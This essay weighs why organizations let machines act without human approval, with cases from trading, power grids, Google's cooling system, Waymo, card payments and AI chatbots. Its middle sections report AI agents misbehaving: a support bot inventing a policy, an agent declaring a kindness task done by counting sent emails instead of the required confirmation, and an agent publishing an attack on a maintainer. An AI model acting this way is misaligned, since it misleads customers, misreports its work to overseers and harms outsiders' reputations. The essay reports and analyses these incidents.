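Effort appears only alongside x here, so once the employer knows x, y adds nothing about how hard the person worked. In every other case y has value, however noisy, if it costs nothing to obtain and use. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) extends this result to situations where Holmstrom's mathematical method may fail, and notes that economists consider the result the most robust finding in this field.

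Holmstrom's example was a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine keeps running. Suppose the machine can also break down because of a part he doesn't control. If the employer can find out which part failed, the repairman should receive more when it was one he doesn't control, because the employer can then separate his work from bad luck.

The fund that wants 20,000 shares has this kind of information. It can compare the price its execution algorithm paid with the market's average price that day, which removes most of the effect of luck. Suppose the algorithm pays an average of $50.40 for shares that cost $50.00 in the morning. The fund spends $8,000 more than it would have at the morning price, but if the market average was $50.45, the algorithm saved it $1,000 by buying at five cents a share below that average.

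A supplier's reaction to an email has no such benchmark. If the supplier raises its prices next year, the email may have contributed, but so may the cost of steel, and nobody can see how the supplier would have responded to a different email. A slightly annoyed reply still gives the company some information. Holmstrom's result implies that this information is worth using if doing so takes no time or money, but it doesn't establish how much the information is worth, and reading a year of correspondence takes time.

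Holmstrom also showed that partial checks can be valuable. An employer can check at random or only after a bad result. If a check reveals exactly what the worker did and the employer can impose a heavy enough penalty, even very rare checks will keep the worker honest. This doesn't carry over to software, which has no wages to lose. A company that checks one in fifty of a chatbot's replies learns roughly how often the chatbot makes mistakes, but the checks don't deter any.

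### Accurate, kind and lawful

Some jobs have one part that is easy to measure and another that isn't. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discussed proposals to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would concentrate on the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the critics could be right even if the tests measure basic skills well. When activities compete for a person's attention, the harder it is to measure some of them, the weaker the reward for the others should be, and in some cases a fixed wage is best.

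In lecture slides about this work, Holmstrom (2018) used the American bank Wells Fargo as an example of getting what you pay for. To meet sales targets, its staff had opened accounts that customers never asked for.

A message to a customer may have to be accurate, kind and lawful at the same time. Suppose a woman writes to a company to say that her father has died and to ask what happens to his account. An agent could draft any of these replies:

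| Draft | Accurate? | Kind? | Lawful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the balance and the deadline for payment, and nothing else | Yes | No | Perhaps not, if she has no right to see the account |
| Offers condolences and says the company has cancelled the debt, which it hasn't | No | At first | Doubtful |
| Offers condolences and explains which documents she needs to send | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Accuracy is the easiest of the three to check because software can compare a balance with the company's records. If the company chose its agent by accuracy alone, it might get the first draft, whereas customers' ratings might favor the second, at least if they were collected before the bill arrived. Whether the company may reveal the balance depends on her legal position, and lawyers could disagree about it.

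Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory is about people, who have limited attention to divide between tasks. A program can check a figure and soften its tone in the same draft, so it doesn't have to choose between accuracy and kindness. The two start to conflict when a company selects or trains the program on a score that includes only one of them.

Two predictions of the theory fit the uneven pattern quite well. One is that organizations will use restrictions where they can't measure performance. A salesperson on commission can have more freedom during working hours than an official on a fixed wage, because the commission gives the salesperson a reason to work on the employer's business. Trading software is like the salesperson. The firm can judge it by results, so it mostly leaves the software alone within set limits. An email agent is more like the official, because its performance is harder to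 measure, and requiring approval for its actions is one way to restrict it.

The other prediction is that an employer should put the tasks that are easiest to measure into one job and the rest into another. A company does something similar when it has an agent search calendars for a free hour and an employee write to the supplier.

### How long a strategy takes to prove itself

Even when everyone agrees on how to measure success, the time it takes to judge a result can vary greatly. Investors often use the Sharpe ratio, a strategy's average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return (a measure of how much it varies). A strategy that beats the safe investment by an average of 10 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 10 points, has a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.

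A good year might just be luck. The t-statistic measures how large the average is compared with the uncertainty about it. That uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the time observed, so

**t ≈ yearly Sharpe ratio × √(years observed)**

A common standard is a t-statistic of 2, which a strategy with no real advantage will reach by luck about one time in 44. The time needed is (2 / Sharpe ratio)² years:

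| Yearly Sharpe ratio | Time to reach t = 2 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 years |
| 1 | 4 years |
| 2 | 1 year |
| 10 | About 10 trading days |

A fast strategy can reach a yearly Sharpe ratio of 10 with only a tiny advantage on each trade. Suppose the average profit per trade is 2% of its standard deviation. If the trades are independent, it takes (2 / 0.02)² = 10,000 of them to reach a t-statistic of 2. A firm that makes 1,000 such trades a day will get there in ten days, and its yearly Sharpe ratio will be about 10. An investor with the same advantage who makes 100 trades a year will need 100 years to reach the same t-statistic.

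It takes less time to learn whether a fast strategy works than a slow one, which may be why a firm like Tyler Capital can let software devise its strategies while a pension fund leaves long-term choices to people. The firm can also replace a bad strategy within weeks.

### When good results mislead

A record of profits can hide the risk of a rare, large loss. Suppose a strategy earns $10,000 on an ordinary day, with a standard deviation of $10,000, but has a one-in-a-thousand chance each day of losing $20 million. On average it loses about $10,000 a day. Yet there is a 78% chance that the large loss doesn't happen in the first year, in which case the strategy will probably show a profit of about $2.5 million and a t-statistic of about 16. A trader who sells insurance against market crashes takes roughly this kind of risk.

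Daily profit reveals small, frequent mistakes but is poor at revealing rare ones. To find those, the firm has to examine what the software holds and estimate how those holdings would fare in a crash. Verifiability is therefore a weaker reason to trust trading software than its quick results suggest, and the firm also has to rely heavily on limits, such as caps on the size of positions.

A track record also loses value when the system changes. In Han's study of model releases, an update changed about one decision in eleven. An organization that had checked 3,000 of an agent's actions without finding an error would know less about the next 3,000 if the provider updated the model in between. Trading firms have to reauthorize an algorithm after a substantial update, but a company that rents a general agent may not learn what has changed.

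Advertising raises a different objection, because it shows that text isn't always hard to verify. Advertisers routinely let software test different wordings on large numbers of people. If 10,000 people see each of two versions, and 2% click on one and 2.5% on the other, the t-statistic for the difference is about 2.4. The software can then switch to the better version without asking anyone. This works because many people see the same text and the software can count their responses. An email to one supplier about one meeting has only one reader and no such response to count.

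But clicks measure only part of what an advertiser wants. A misleading headline may get the most clicks and annoy the people who clicked. This is the same problem as with the teachers, and it may be why a manager usually approves marketing text before software sends it out.

### Do organizations automate verifiable tasks first?

A direct test would compare tasks that differ in how easily people can check the results but have similar stakes, speed and reversibility. Software engineering seems to support the idea that verifiability matters, since automated tests can check much of a program within minutes and coding makes up a large share of what agents do. But programmers can also undo most changes before release, and the people who build agents are programmers who may have started with the work they knew.

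Relays also fit the explanation, because engineers can test them. Serious faults may be too rare on any one line to give a relay much of a track record, so engineers feed it artificial measurements and check whether it opens the breaker when it should. If it is set to act below 24 ohms, they can test it at 23 and 25. These tests verify that the relay follows its setting, but not that the setting is right, as the Spanish case showed.

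Companies often let chatbots reply to complaints without approval, even though a single reply is about as difficult to judge as an email to a supplier. But a company whose chatbot sends 100,000 replies a month can count how many customers complain or get in touch again, and can compare two versions of the chatbot as it would two advertisements. It can then tell whether replies are getting better on average, though it may not know whether a particular reply was good. An employee's agent sends only a few emails a day, to different people for different reasons, so their average would mean very little.

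The biggest problem for this explanation is that people's work is often just as hard to verify. A human fund manager with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 also needs 16 years to reach a t-statistic of 2, and few funds wait that long before giving a manager money to invest. Companies let new employees write to suppliers within days of starting, although nobody can tell whether their emails are the best possible replies either. Poor verifiability explains why a company can't be confident that an agent writes good emails, but not why it accepts the same uncertainty from a person.

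## Does reputational harm explain it?

Companies may accept uncertainty about a new employee's emails but not about an agent's because outsiders react differently to a machine. A customer might forgive a clumsy email from a person but complain publicly about the same email from a program. If so, the same mistake would do more harm to the company's reputation when an agent makes it.

The loss per error, L, has two parts:

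**L = D + R**

D is the direct loss, such as the time it takes to correct a wrong meeting date. R is the reputational harm, such as the lost profit from a customer who leaves. In the earlier example of an email about a meeting, an error caused a direct loss of $20, too little to justify a $2 review. With the same error rates, review pays only if the average error costs more than about $133. But suppose one in a hundred of these errors ends a business relationship worth $20,000. R then averages $200 and L is $220, so the email isn't low-stakes even though D is small. Each $2 review prevents an average of $3.30 in losses.

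A message can damage an organization's reputation because its content is wrong, because the organization is bound by it, or because people object to a machine writing it at all.

### Cursor's invented login policy

In April 2025, customers of Cursor, an AI coding tool, were being logged out whenever they switched devices. When one of them asked why, an AI support bot called "Sam" replied by email that Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature", eWeek reported. The policy didn't exist, and the logouts were caused by a bug.

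The direct loss was tiny, since a second email could have corrected the first. But the customer posted about the error on Reddit and Hacker News, and reports of cancelled subscriptions followed (Goldman 2025, *A customer support AI went rogue*). Cursor's cofounder Michael Truell apologized on Reddit. The company also refunded the customer and began to label AI support replies, according to The Register, as quoted in Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*.

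The invented policy annoyed people, and so did being misled into thinking "Sam" was human. Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, wrote that users hate being tricked this way. Even a correct answer from "Sam" might have caused some resentment if customers had found out it came from a machine.

The lasting damage seems to have been small. Cursor had about $100 million in annual revenue at the time, and by November it had passed $1 billion in annualized revenue (Nolan, 2025, *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk*). It might have grown faster without the incident, but a company can survive a very public mistake by its bot if customers want the product enough.

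### Air Canada's refund

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that travellers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt bought two flights for about C$1,640 and applied for the discount within a week. Air Canada later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but would not refund the difference.

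*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, because a company must take reasonable care that what it tells customers is accurate. Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and customers had no reason to think that one part of the site was more accurate than another. The airline also relied on the terms of its contract but didn't provide a copy of them.

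The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, based on the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the reduced fare. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. The tribunal didn't enforce the chatbot's promise as a contract, but the airline paid roughly what the chatbot had led Moffatt to expect.

Four days after the decision, the Washington Post ran a story on it, which Business Law Today cites. If an employee had given the same wrong answer by phone, Air Canada might have owed the same C$812, but probably few people would have heard about it. Nobody has published an estimate of what the publicity cost Air Canada. The case also isn't clear evidence about modern AI, because the decision doesn't identify the type of chatbot and the conversation predates ChatGPT's release.

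### The thank-you email to Rob Pike

On Christmas Day 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 emailed Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go, to thank him warmly for his life's work. The Anthropic model was working as an agent in AI Village, a project run by the nonprofit Sage that gives AI agents computers, email accounts and a shared goal. That week the goal was to do random acts of kindness.

Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, reconstructed what happened from the project's logs. The agent found Pike's address in the public record of a change to Go's code, wrote six paragraphs and sent them. Sage had told the agents that an act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it, but the agent declared the act complete after checking only that the number of emails in its "sent" folder had risen from 58 to 59.

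Pike wrote that he couldn't remember the last time he was so angry. He accused the AI industry of wasting enormous resources and was furious that it would have a machine thank him for simpler software. He didn't complain about errors in the email. Someone with milder views might have deleted it and forgotten about it.

Pike wasn't the only one who objected. The agents sent hundreds of these emails, according to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the project's own account, which an AI model wrote and which carries a warning about possible inaccuracies. The owner of a chair-caning business replied warmly, but the programmer Dan Abramov asked the agents to tell one another that spamming people is not a kindness, and Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, replied "Stop." Some people also blamed Anthropic, which had nothing to do with the project, because the email carried its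 model's name.

### An agent's attack on a programmer

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun harmed the reputation of an outsider, Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing charts in Python. After he rejected a code change the agent had proposed, it published a blog post accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

The agent ran on OpenClaw, the software that Pochampally and colleagues tested with students. Its anonymous operator later said they had neither ordered the post nor read it before publication. When the agent told them about comments on its work, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending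 to be an AI. Part of his evidence is that the post appeared eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity, which he worked out from public records.

The operator was anonymous, so they had little reputation to lose, and they gave the agent almost complete freedom. The reputational explanation would predict this, but one hobbyist is weak evidence about organizations.

### How people judge AI-assisted messages

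Experiments can test more systematically whether people mind that a machine wrote a message. Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman surveyed 1,158 full-time professionals in the United States (reported in Dolan, 2025, *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere*). Each read one of eight versions of an email congratulating a team on reaching its goals. The versions differed in whether the sender was the respondent or their supervisor and in how much of the text AI wrote.

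Dolan and the University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?* give these results for emails from supervisors:

| Share of respondents who agreed that... | Light AI assistance | Heavy AI assistance |
|---|---|---|
| the supervisor was the author | 93% | 25%, if the supervisor's prompt was hidden |
| the supervisor was sincere | 83% | 40% to 52% |
| the message was professional | 95% | 69% to 73% |

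Respondents didn't consider the heavily assisted emails less effective, and most were comfortable with a supervisor using AI for this purpose. They judged their own use of AI more leniently than their boss's. Many thought AI was less suitable for praise or support than for reminders and factual updates. A congratulatory email is therefore close to a worst case, and an email rescheduling a meeting should cause much less resentment.

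*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) summarizes 13 experiments that Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran with more than 5,000 participants. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less if its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less if the designers disclosed it. Trust fell even when participants learned that a person had reviewed the AI's output.

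People had less trust in someone who disclosed using AI than in an AI that did the same task by itself, according to Glessmer (2025). This may help explain why companies let chatbots reply freely. A customer who opens a chat window expects a machine, so an automatic reply doesn't disappoint them the way it would in an email that an AI agent sent in an employee's name.

In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann (2026) investigated why trust falls. They had 94 people imagine working at a warehouse and read a letter in which its managing director dismissed a colleague. Half learned that the director had drafted the letter with ChatGPT, while the others saw only a spinning loading symbol. Average trust in the director was 2.38 in the group that knew about ChatGPT and 2.81 in the other.

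This difference is 0.46 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who hadn't been told about ChatGPT would trust the director more about 63% of the time, assuming trust follows a bell-shaped distribution in both groups. The effect is moderate, and the sample was small. The participants had also never met the director, so an established business relationship might suffer less.

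### Do people forgive machines less?

An influential 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues examined what they called algorithm aversion. *Algorithmic appreciation or aversion* (de Jong, 2020) summarizes the basic finding as people losing far more trust in a computer than in a person after similar mistakes. Applied to email, this would give the same error a higher R if an agent made it than if a person did.

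Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Let the Machine Decide*, found that the type of task matters too, because consumers trust algorithms less for tasks that people usually approach with intuition or emotion. They ran four online experiments with more than 1,400 participants and two field studies with more than 56,000, according to a summary of the paper. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* describes one of the field studies, in which they used Facebook to advertise dating advice from an algorithm. More people clicked when the advertisement said that objective data was the best way to choose a partner. People's reactions therefore depend partly on how they perceive the task, and that perception can be changed to some extent.

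Later research makes the aversion look weaker and less general:

- Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people actually preferred advice from an algorithm across a variety of estimates and forecasts.
- Qin and colleagues combined 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants in 2025. People readily turned to AI for forecasts of stock prices, according to MIT Sloan. They prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a person and see no need for personal treatment, as MIT's *How we really judge AI* explains.
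- Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) analysed 440 results from 76,142 participants. The average effect was a d of −0.21, less than half the size of the effect in the dismissal-letter experiment, and it varied a lot by context. The project's page, *Welcome To Our Meta-Analysis Online Repository*, adds that more realistic studies find smaller effects.
- Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, found no aversion at all when participants evaluated answers to economic questions, including subjective ones.

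The finding about stock forecasts fits the contrast between trades and emails. People see trading as calculation, while an email to a supplier calls for some knowledge of the supplier. But these studies mostly measured whose advice or work people preferred, so they don't show how much business a company loses after its software makes a mistake.

### Trading and grid failures also ruin reputations

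Knight Capital's reputation suffered badly in 2012, and Red Eléctrica had to defend itself publicly after the Iberian blackout. Yet trading firms and grid companies let machines act without human approval, so fear of public blame is not enough to make organizations require it.

Perhaps the cases differ in the ratio of reputational to direct loss. In the example of the meeting email, R was $200 and D was $20, a ratio of 10. Knight lost more than $460 million directly, so even if damage to its reputation had cost another $460 million, the ratio would have been only about 1. For Air Canada, the ratio would exceed 10 if the publicity cost the airline more than about C$8,000 in profit, which seems plausible.

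The ratio shows why people underestimate the stakes of a message, but not whether approval is worthwhile. A ratio of 10 on a direct loss of $1 wouldn't justify a $2 review.

A more useful difference is that outsiders rarely see small trading errors. If software pays five cents too much per share, only the fund and its broker are likely to notice, so R is close to zero. A trading error usually becomes a public embarrassment only once it is large, and a loss limit can stop the software before then. Every email has a recipient who may notice even a small mistake and forward it to thousands of people. No control inside the company can then cap the damage. Reputational harm therefore strengthens the capped-loss explanation, because it is a large part of the loss that companies can't cap when they send a message.

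Reputational harm explains power grids less well. When a relay disconnects a street, every resident notices, yet grid companies let it act without approval. Customers may be angry about the outage, but they probably care little whether an operator approved it. A fault that spread while the relay waited for approval would harm the company's reputation more.

Chatbots are harder to explain this way. The Cursor and Air Canada incidents both involved software that already had authority to reply, and neither company is known to have then required employees to approve every message. Cursor labelled its AI replies, while Air Canada told Moffatt it had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. By December 2025, Cursor was using AI to handle about 80% of its own employees' support tickets. Reputational risk doesn't stop companies from delegating messages when the volume is high and recipients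 expect a machine.

### Does approval prevent the harm or supply someone to blame?

An employee who knew Cursor's login rules would probably have stopped Sam's email, and one who knew Air Canada's refund policy could have corrected the chatbot. But a reviewer who checked the email to Pike only for errors might have approved it. To prevent the harm, the reviewer would have had to ask whether a machine should be thanking strangers at all.

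An organization can answer that question once for a whole class of messages. AI Village did so when it told its agents not to email anyone who hadn't contacted them first. Willison had objected that the agents were writing to strangers without human review, and the rule dealt with the problem without requiring someone to read each email.

Human approval helps least when people object that a machine wrote the message. The supervisors in Cardon and Coman's scenarios sent the messages, so they had presumably approved the text, but respondents still doubted their sincerity. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, mentioning human review didn't remove the loss of trust.

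Sending the email under an employee's name without mentioning AI avoids the loss of trust only while nobody finds out. Schilke and Reimann found that trust falls even further when someone else exposes the use of AI. If, for example, admitting it reduces a recipient's trust by 18% and exposure reduces it by 30%, staying silent loses less trust on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 60%. The penalty for admitting AI use therefore gives people a reason to hide it. Approval may protect a company's reputation partly because it lets a machine's text pass as an employee's.

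The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has described how a person who had little control over an automated system's behaviour can absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. An employee who approves 200 of an agent's emails a day, at five seconds each, can't check the facts in them but may still be held responsible for every one.

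Blame is sometimes fair. While covering the attack on Shambaugh, the news site Ars Technica published quotes attributed to him that an AI tool had made up. Its senior AI reporter apologized and took responsibility. The reporter had chosen to use the tool and could have checked the quotes with Shambaugh, so this wasn't a moral crumple zone. Shambaugh considers it an example of accountability working, because readers knew whom to hold responsible, which they didn't in the case of MJ Rathbun.

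How often reviewers change or stop a message is one sign of which purpose an approval serves. If an employee has approved 5,000 emails without altering one, either the agent makes hardly any mistakes or the employee doesn't catch them. Either way, the approval prevents very little, and a company that keeps it may mainly want a name to attach to the email. That name may not protect the company from outsiders. The tribunal held Air Canada responsible for a reply that no employee had approved, and nothing in its reasoning suggests that an employee's approval would have helped.

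### Will attitudes change?

People may stop minding AI-written messages once most messages are written that way. Schilke and Reimann (2026) argue that disclosing AI use strikes people as a departure from normal practice, which leads them to question the sender's effort and sincerity. If so, fewer people would ask those questions as AI use becomes routine.

The evidence so far is mixed on whether the penalty for disclosing AI use is fading. Reimann told Ober that trust fell even among people who were very familiar with AI and used it often. *The authenticity penalty* describes 16 experiments on creative writing with 27,491 participants, in which disclosing AI use lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%. The effect stayed about the same over the course of the experiments. But *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, a January 2026 study of news readers, found that only some ways of disclosing AI use reduced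 trust. None of these studies followed the same people through 2026, when AI use grew quickly, so they can't show whether attitudes are softening. According to a University of Arizona article, Schilke and Reimann consider it unclear whether the penalty will fade.

People may keep doubting the effort behind a message written with AI even after AI use stops surprising them. A thank-you note is valued partly because somebody took the time to write it, and better AI doesn't change that. In the dismissal-letter experiment, how typical the director's methods seemed no longer predicted trust once the researchers accounted for how committed and authentic he seemed. They take this to mean that unfamiliarity lowers trust by making people doubt commitment and authenticity. But they measured these impressions rather than varying them, so people could also have these doubts without being surprised. If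 so, getting used to AI wouldn't remove the doubts.

If so, resentment should fade sooner for meeting reminders than for thanks or condolences. Companies that require approval mainly to protect their reputation could then drop that requirement for reminders first.

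## Do speed, bounded tasks and liability explain more?

A protective relay has to act before an operator could approve it, regardless of how customers feel about the outage. Speed is therefore an obvious alternative to reversibility, observability, verifiability and reputational harm as an explanation for why organizations let machines act alone. Other possible explanations are how narrow the machine's task is, how often it makes mistakes, who is liable for them, and how an organization divides authority among its own people.

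### When there is no time to ask

In the decision rule from the first section, delay is part of the cost of asking. If w is the value of the reviewer's time, d the loss for each second of delay and t the number of seconds, then

**Cost of asking = w + d × t**

A market maker is a firm that constantly offers both to buy and to sell a share and profits from the gap between its two prices. If it offers to sell 1,000 shares at $50.01 each and news then raises their value to $50.10, anyone can buy them for nine cents less than they are worth until the firm changes its offer. Selling all 1,000 at the old price would cost the firm $90. If a person has to approve the new price, faster traders will accept the old one first.

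When an action is due before a person could answer, as it is for a relay, asking amounts to not acting.

But many machines act alone on tasks that aren't urgent. Automatic generation control has several minutes to correct an imbalance, and a delivery notice could wait an hour. Urgent tasks aren't always automated, either. In April 2025, Spain's grid operators had less than a minute to connect shunt reactors by hand.

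Speed is also partly a result of automation. Specialists at the New York Stock Exchange used to take up to 30 seconds over an auction. Prices now move too fast for a person to approve each order, largely because other firms' software moves them. Speed explains why no trading firm can easily go back to manual approval, but it explains less well why firms first let software trade without it.

### Google's data-centre cooling

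Google gave software authority over a task that left plenty of time to ask a person for approval. In 2016 its AI lab DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for the pumps, chillers and cooling towers in Google's data centres. Evans and Gao (2016) explain in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* that neural networks trained on past sensor data predicted how much energy the building would use for every unit its computers used. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour so the system could reject settings that would break operating limits.

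The team tested the system in a working data centre by switching it on and off. Energy use fell sharply while the system was on and rose again when it was switched off. Cooling used 40% less energy, which reduced the site's total overhead (the energy that doesn't reach the computers) by 15%.

At this stage, staff vetted the recommendations and carried them out. In 2018 Google let the software control the cooling directly at several data centres. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe a cycle that repeats every five minutes:

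1. The system collects readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use.
3. The software discards actions it isn't confident about, and picks those that save the most energy within safety limits set by the operators.
4. The data centre's own control system checks the chosen actions against a separate set of limits and carries them out.

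Software monitors the cooling continuously, and if the AI breaks a limit, control passes smoothly to a neutral state. Operators can override the AI or switch it off at any time, and conventional rules then take over.

The change came from the operators, who told DeepMind that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. A five-minute cycle produces 288 decisions a day, so an operator who spent two minutes on each would need 9.6 hours a day. Asking an operator each time was burdensome because the decisions were frequent, though none was especially urgent.

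Savings under direct control grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later, as the training data grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. The 40% figure from 2016 isn't comparable, because it came from a test at one site and used a different measure. Google had also restricted the 2018 system to a narrower range of conditions, giving up some savings for safety.

Cooling was about as reversible and as easy to measure in 2018 as in 2016, so neither explains why Google removed the approval step. The effort of getting approval probably does, but it is hard to be sure because Google added safeguards and narrowed the limits at the same time, and the account comes from the people who built the system. The case still contrasts usefully with power grids, where learned software mostly advises. Google owned both the software and the building, and the staff responsible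 for keeping the servers cool had asked for the change.

### What a boundary makes possible

Organizations give authority to some machines with few possible actions and to others with many. A relay can only open the breaker or leave it closed, so engineers can test it thoroughly. The cooling system chooses among billions of combinations, too many for anyone to test one by one.

Google could still bound the task because software can check any combination against temperature and pressure limits before using it. A 100-word email drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has up to 10^400 possible versions, but it is hard to bound mainly because no instrument measures whether a sentence promises too much. A company can avoid this problem by giving its software a template, which makes a delivery notice as easy to test as a relay.

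A short list of actions isn't enough if the machine can meet an unlimited range of situations. A driverless car can do little more than steer, accelerate and brake, but a turn that is safe on an empty road could kill a nearby cyclist. Regulators therefore approve an operational design domain, meaning the places and conditions in which the car may drive itself. According to a Waymo letter to a Californian regulator, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved a larger domain for the company in November 2025, adding San Diego, Sacramento and other areas.

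### Waymo in the city and on the freeway

California requires manufacturers to test with a safety driver and then without one before they can apply to carry the public. For ordinary cars, each phase must cover at least 50,000 miles, according to *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026). Even if a car drove that distance without a crash, the regulator could be 95% confident only that it crashes less than once in about 17,000 miles. Human drivers injure someone far less often than that, so although the required testing can reveal a badly faulty car, it can't prove that a car is safe.

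Waymo has a much longer record, with more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had over that distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. If those figures are right, putting a person in charge of every decision would cause more injuries.

California nevertheless barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame six days earlier. Another had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. The DMV called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety", although Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. The company kept providing more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

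The company, the regulator and the week were the same in both settings. On any road, a fatal crash is irreversible and the car has to react faster than a remote supervisor could approve its actions. The difference was a known weakness in construction zones. Similar incidents had led to a restriction in May, and Waymo's cars kept entering these zones after the company had taken corrective action. Mistakes are also more dangerous at freeway speeds.

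An average over 270 million miles barely measures that weakness. Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California only in November 2025, so most of those miles were probably on city streets, and very few can have been in freeway construction zones. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that the record is also hard to interpret because Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles.

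The DMV could respond narrowly because it had granted authority by type of road. It added a freeway restriction to Waymo's existing permit, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Its action against another company, Cruise, was broader. Cruise lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a driver, according to a California State Assembly paper.

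Waymo also suspended freeway rides in other states, where California's order didn't apply. A company may therefore restrict its own machines before anyone forces it to, whether because it fears a crash, a lawsuit or more bad publicity.

### Error rates and card payments

Organizations sometimes let a machine act alone even when its error rate is high. Card issuers use software to block suspicious payments within moments. Suppose that approving a fraudulent $80 payment loses the issuer $80, while blocking a genuine one costs it $4 in fees and goodwill. By Horvitz's threshold, the software should block the payment if the chance of fraud exceeds 4 / (80 + 4), or about 5%. Near that threshold, about 19 out of 20 blocked payments are genuine. The issuer accepts these mistakes because each costs it only $4, and the customer can usually confirm the purchase and try again.

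Card issuers commonly have people handle disputes, even when the amount is the same. If a customer says that an $80 lamp never arrived and the shop says it did, someone may have to compare the delivery record with what the customer says. Software collects documents and can settle simple cases, but hard ones usually go to staff. Staff have time for this because US law generally gives issuers up to 90 days to resolve an error on a credit card bill.

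Speed clearly matters, because a shopper at the till can't wait 90 days for a decision. But blocking a payment and settling a dispute also involve different questions. The software that blocks payments estimates the probability of fraud from patterns in millions of transactions, while a dispute depends on what happened to a single item, such as a lamp. A block can also be lifted later, whereas a decision on a dispute is often final.

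An organization that looks only at an agent's average error rate can miss which tasks are worth reviewing. In the first section's example, an agent made errors in 2% of emails, each error cost $400, and a review cost $2. Suppose the agent can sort its emails into two groups, 90% with an error rate of 0.2% and 10% with a rate of 18.2%, which still averages 2%. Reviewing an email from the safer group saves at most 80 cents on average, less than the review costs, so the agent should send those emails without asking and ask about the rest.

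The sorting helps only if the agent's confidence is reliable. Google's cooling system could check its predictions against later sensor readings 288 times a day. An agent gets far less feedback on its emails.

### Who pays for a mistake

If the law makes clear who pays for a machine's errors, a company can budget for the expected cost. Trading firms, power companies and companies that write to customers are all responsible for their software's errors, but the amounts they are likely to pay differ greatly.

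An exchange member must honour nearly every trade its software makes, as Knight Capital had to, but it can cap its possible loss in advance.

Power companies often owe customers very little for an outage. In many US states, the terms of supply make the company liable only for gross negligence. A relay that wrongly cuts off a street may cost residents thousands of dollars in lost trade and spoiled food, but the company may pay almost none of it. When the company decides how to set its relays, it therefore counts a smaller loss than society bears, which is one reason regulators set reliability standards instead of leaving relay settings to the companies.

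If a customer reasonably acts on what a company writes, the company may have to pay for the resulting loss. Air Canada owed only C$812 for its chatbot's error, but an equally short wrong answer about whether a factory's insurance covers floods could cost millions.

Settled liability, in the sense of knowing who pays, therefore doesn't distinguish the domains where organizations let machines act alone from those where they don't. Knowing roughly how much would be owed is a better guide, and that again depends on whether the company can cap the harm.

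### Have insurers excluded AI errors or priced them?

Insurance could turn an unpredictable loss into a known premium. For years, ordinary business policies probably covered many AI errors because they didn't mention AI, an arrangement lawyers call "silent AI". During 2025 and 2026, some insurers began to exclude these errors, and others began to charge for covering them.

In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard wording many US insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies. They exclude injury or damage arising from generative AI, which Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes Verisk as defining as a system trained on data that can "create content or responses". This definition includes chatbots but not relays that follow a fixed rule. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the insurer Berkley had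 already introduced a broader "absolute" exclusion in 2025 for policies that cover directors' decisions and professional errors. It applies to almost any use of AI, including messages written with it.

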